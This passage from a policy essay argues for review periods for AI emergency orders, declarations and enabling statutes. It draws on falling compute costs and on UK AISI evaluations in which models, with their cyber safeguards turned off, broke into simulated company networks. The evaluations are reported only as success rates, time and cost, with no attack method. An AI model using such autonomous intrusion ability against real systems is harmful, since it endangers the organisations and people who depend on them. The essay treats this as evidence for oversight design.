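Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the cost of cyberattacks fell at the same rate, an attack that needed $10,000 of computing at the start of an emergency would need about $5,300 after 90 days and $770 after a year.

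The fall is 66% per quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% per quarter two years later. An AI emergency would probably concern a new ability, so the 66% figure may be more relevant.

These estimates are rough. Roodman's full study, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of hacking may not follow the same path. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 1.5 to 1.8 in 90 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, a cost estimate would be badly out of date by a yearly review.

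British tests show the change in cyber ability more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. A rule requiring a review only when a company releases a new model would not have triggered one after that improvement.

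AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real attack on a defended company could be harder.

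A government that reviewed an AI emergency in April 2026 and scheduled the next review for a year later would still have been relying on the April results when the December result came out. Even with quarterly reviews in July, October and January, it would have waited about a month to consider the December result. A fixed calendar needs a way to call an early review when important evidence arrives.

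Zero Energy also shows why the interval between reviews can't be arbitrarily short. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the test. A reviewer who wanted an equally demanding test of a new danger would have to complete at least one quarterly review without it, unless a testing institute had already built something suitable.

Estimates of the pace of AI progress also change. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two newer models then beat both trends. The measure has limits, since only six of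 the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Still, a planner who set a review period in November would have had good reason to shorten it by February.

Fast progress can also be a reason to keep an order in place. The danger grew between April and December, and a July review that relied on the April results might have lifted an order shortly before stronger models arrived. Reviewers should be able to strengthen an order as well as lift it. But a growing danger doesn't always call for emergency powers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organizations to reassess their own defenses.

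### Different periods for orders, declarations and statutes

A single emergency order probably needs the shortest period. It concerns a particular model or data center and burdens a few companies, and the developer can often produce new evidence within weeks. Thirty days would be a reasonable first period.

The main objection to a fixed 30-day cycle is that reviews can fall at the wrong point in testing. In the Calder case, reviews would have fallen on March 31, April 30, May 30 and June 29. The April review would have come four days into the partner stage, when there was almost nothing to review. After the first 30 days, officials could instead set the next review for the end of a test stage, with a limit of perhaps 60 days.

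Staffing also limits how often orders can be reviewed. Ten orders with monthly reviews would require 120 decisions a year, and the American government's AI testing center has only about 30 people. A longer maximum period between reviews would let staff do fewer reviews and do each one properly. But for an order meant to keep a hacking ability away from criminals, officials shouldn't wait much longer than four months, the shortest lag between frontier and open-weight models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

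The declaration can run longer, because it answers a broader question and a legislature should vote on it. Three months, the period South Africa allows for each extension, looks about right for AI. Spain's experience shows the problem with going much shorter or longer. Under its first COVID-19 state of alarm, the government had to ask parliament for an extension every 15 days, as Avaz reported. For the second, it obtained a single six-month extension. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by 6 to 4 in 2021 that the second state of alarm was unconstitutional, partly because parliament had no checks on the prime minister during those six months, according to ElNacional.cat.

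Fortnightly votes may well have made the government want a long extension, though the change could have had other causes. If lawmakers set the period so short that every vote feels like a nuisance, they may later agree to one that is far too long.

The first vote could come after 30 days, with later ones every 90. In the illustrative model this adds no risk over a year, because there are still only four reviews, on days 30, 120, 210 and 300. An early vote would make the government explain its reasons while it could easily change course, even though a frightened legislature will probably approve almost anything in the first month, as the French National Assembly did in 2015.

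The statute that creates the powers needs to run for years at a time. If it lapses, the government loses the ability to respond to any new AI danger, so a wrongful lapse is worse than losing one order. Regulators also need time to hire people, and few specialists will join an office that may close in six months.

A permanent statute would still be a mistake. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, they would fall about 169-fold in two years and 2,197-fold in three. Nobody should count on that rate continuing, but definitions of a dangerous system written at the start of the term could be useless by the end. A two-year term would give every Congress a vote, while the new office would get a fairer trial with three. Two years is safer unless the law also requires a published review of its definitions every year, in which case three seems slightly better to me.

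### When the legislature cannot vote

If an emergency needs approval to continue, it can end just because nobody was able to vote. A bridging extension would deal with this by continuing the emergency for a short time without a vote.

The bridge could end five days after the chamber is next able to vote or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The 30-day limit would have covered the three weeks the House spent without a Speaker in 2023. The bridge should keep existing orders in force but allow no new kinds of order. A stricter version would keep only measures whose lapse could have effects nobody could reverse, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights.

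A majority might prefer a bridge to a recorded vote. House leaders stopped the calendar in 2025 to avoid voting on tariffs, and they could do something similar here. The law should therefore deny a bridge to a chamber that has recessed or changed its own rules to prevent the vote. A few weeks before its ruling on the second state of alarm, Spain's court found the "closure" of Congress during the first wave unconstitutional, according to ElNacional.cat.

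### Evidence that the government cannot publish

Some evidence for an AI emergency will be secret, because it describes an unfixed security flaw or reveals how an intelligence agency learned of a threat. Legislators could examine it in a closed session and then vote in public. The government would publish a short finding that states the type of danger, the orders still in force and why ordinary law is not enough.

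A public summary need not help attackers much. AISI released the success rates of the attacks on Zero Energy, and the time and cost of the attacks are also public. Outsiders could use figures like these to judge whether a danger had grown since the last review.

A serious weakness of closed sessions is that members may hear only the government's side. They could appoint an independent technical adviser with a security clearance to argue against renewal. The developer should usually see the evidence about its model, since it often holds the logs and is the only party that can fix it. Officials might have to withhold an informant's name, but they would rarely need to hide the flaw from the engineers who must repair it.

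Even then, a member who votes against renewal can't fully explain why, because the evidence is secret, and may be blamed for a later attack. This pushes members toward renewal, so secret evidence is a reason to keep the period between reviews short.

### Bargaining over the deadline

A deadline lets anyone with a decisive vote demand something in return for renewal. An AI emergency could lapse over a largely unrelated dispute, as Section 702 did in June 2026. In the model, such disputes raise q for reasons unconnected to the danger.

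Legislators could hold the renewal vote two weeks before the expiry date and bar unrelated amendments. If the vote failed, they would have time for a second. If the second vote renewed half of the needed emergencies that would otherwise lapse, the chance of a wrongful lapse over a year of quarterly reviews would fall from 19% to about 10%.

The second attempt would also renew some emergencies that should have ended. If it renewed half of those too, r would rise from 90% to 95%, and the average overstay would grow from 28.5 months to 58.5. A second vote is therefore easier to defend if the government must bring new evidence or drop some of the powers it asked for.

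Shorter periods between reviews create more occasions for bargaining, but they make each bargain less valuable. A senator who trades a vote to renew emergency powers for three months gives the president much less than one whose vote renews them for a year.

### Waiting out the expiry date

If an emergency order's expiry date is public, adversaries know how long to wait. Foreign hackers might stay quiet until the order lapses, and reviewers could wrongly conclude that the threat has passed.

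Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a group can still attack, and a 20% chance that a capable group would attack in any given month. After three months without an attack, they should lower the 50% to about 34%. But if a capable group would certainly wait for the expiry date, the quiet months aren't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Officials should give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the adversary's choices, such as whether hospitals have repaired the flaw.

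Attackers who wait give defenders more time to make those repairs. Waiting may still benefit them, since the computing for an attack could cost about half as much after three months. Cheap, harmless security measures should therefore move into ordinary rules before the emergency ends, so that defenses don't all lapse at once.

A developer might also withhold its logs for 30 days in the hope that officials will have too little evidence to renew the emergency. The law could pause the countdown to expiry while a developer refuses access that an order validly requires. Officials could abuse this by calling every answer incomplete, so a judge should decide within a few days whether the developer is really refusing, and the countdown should resume as soon as the developer hands over the material.
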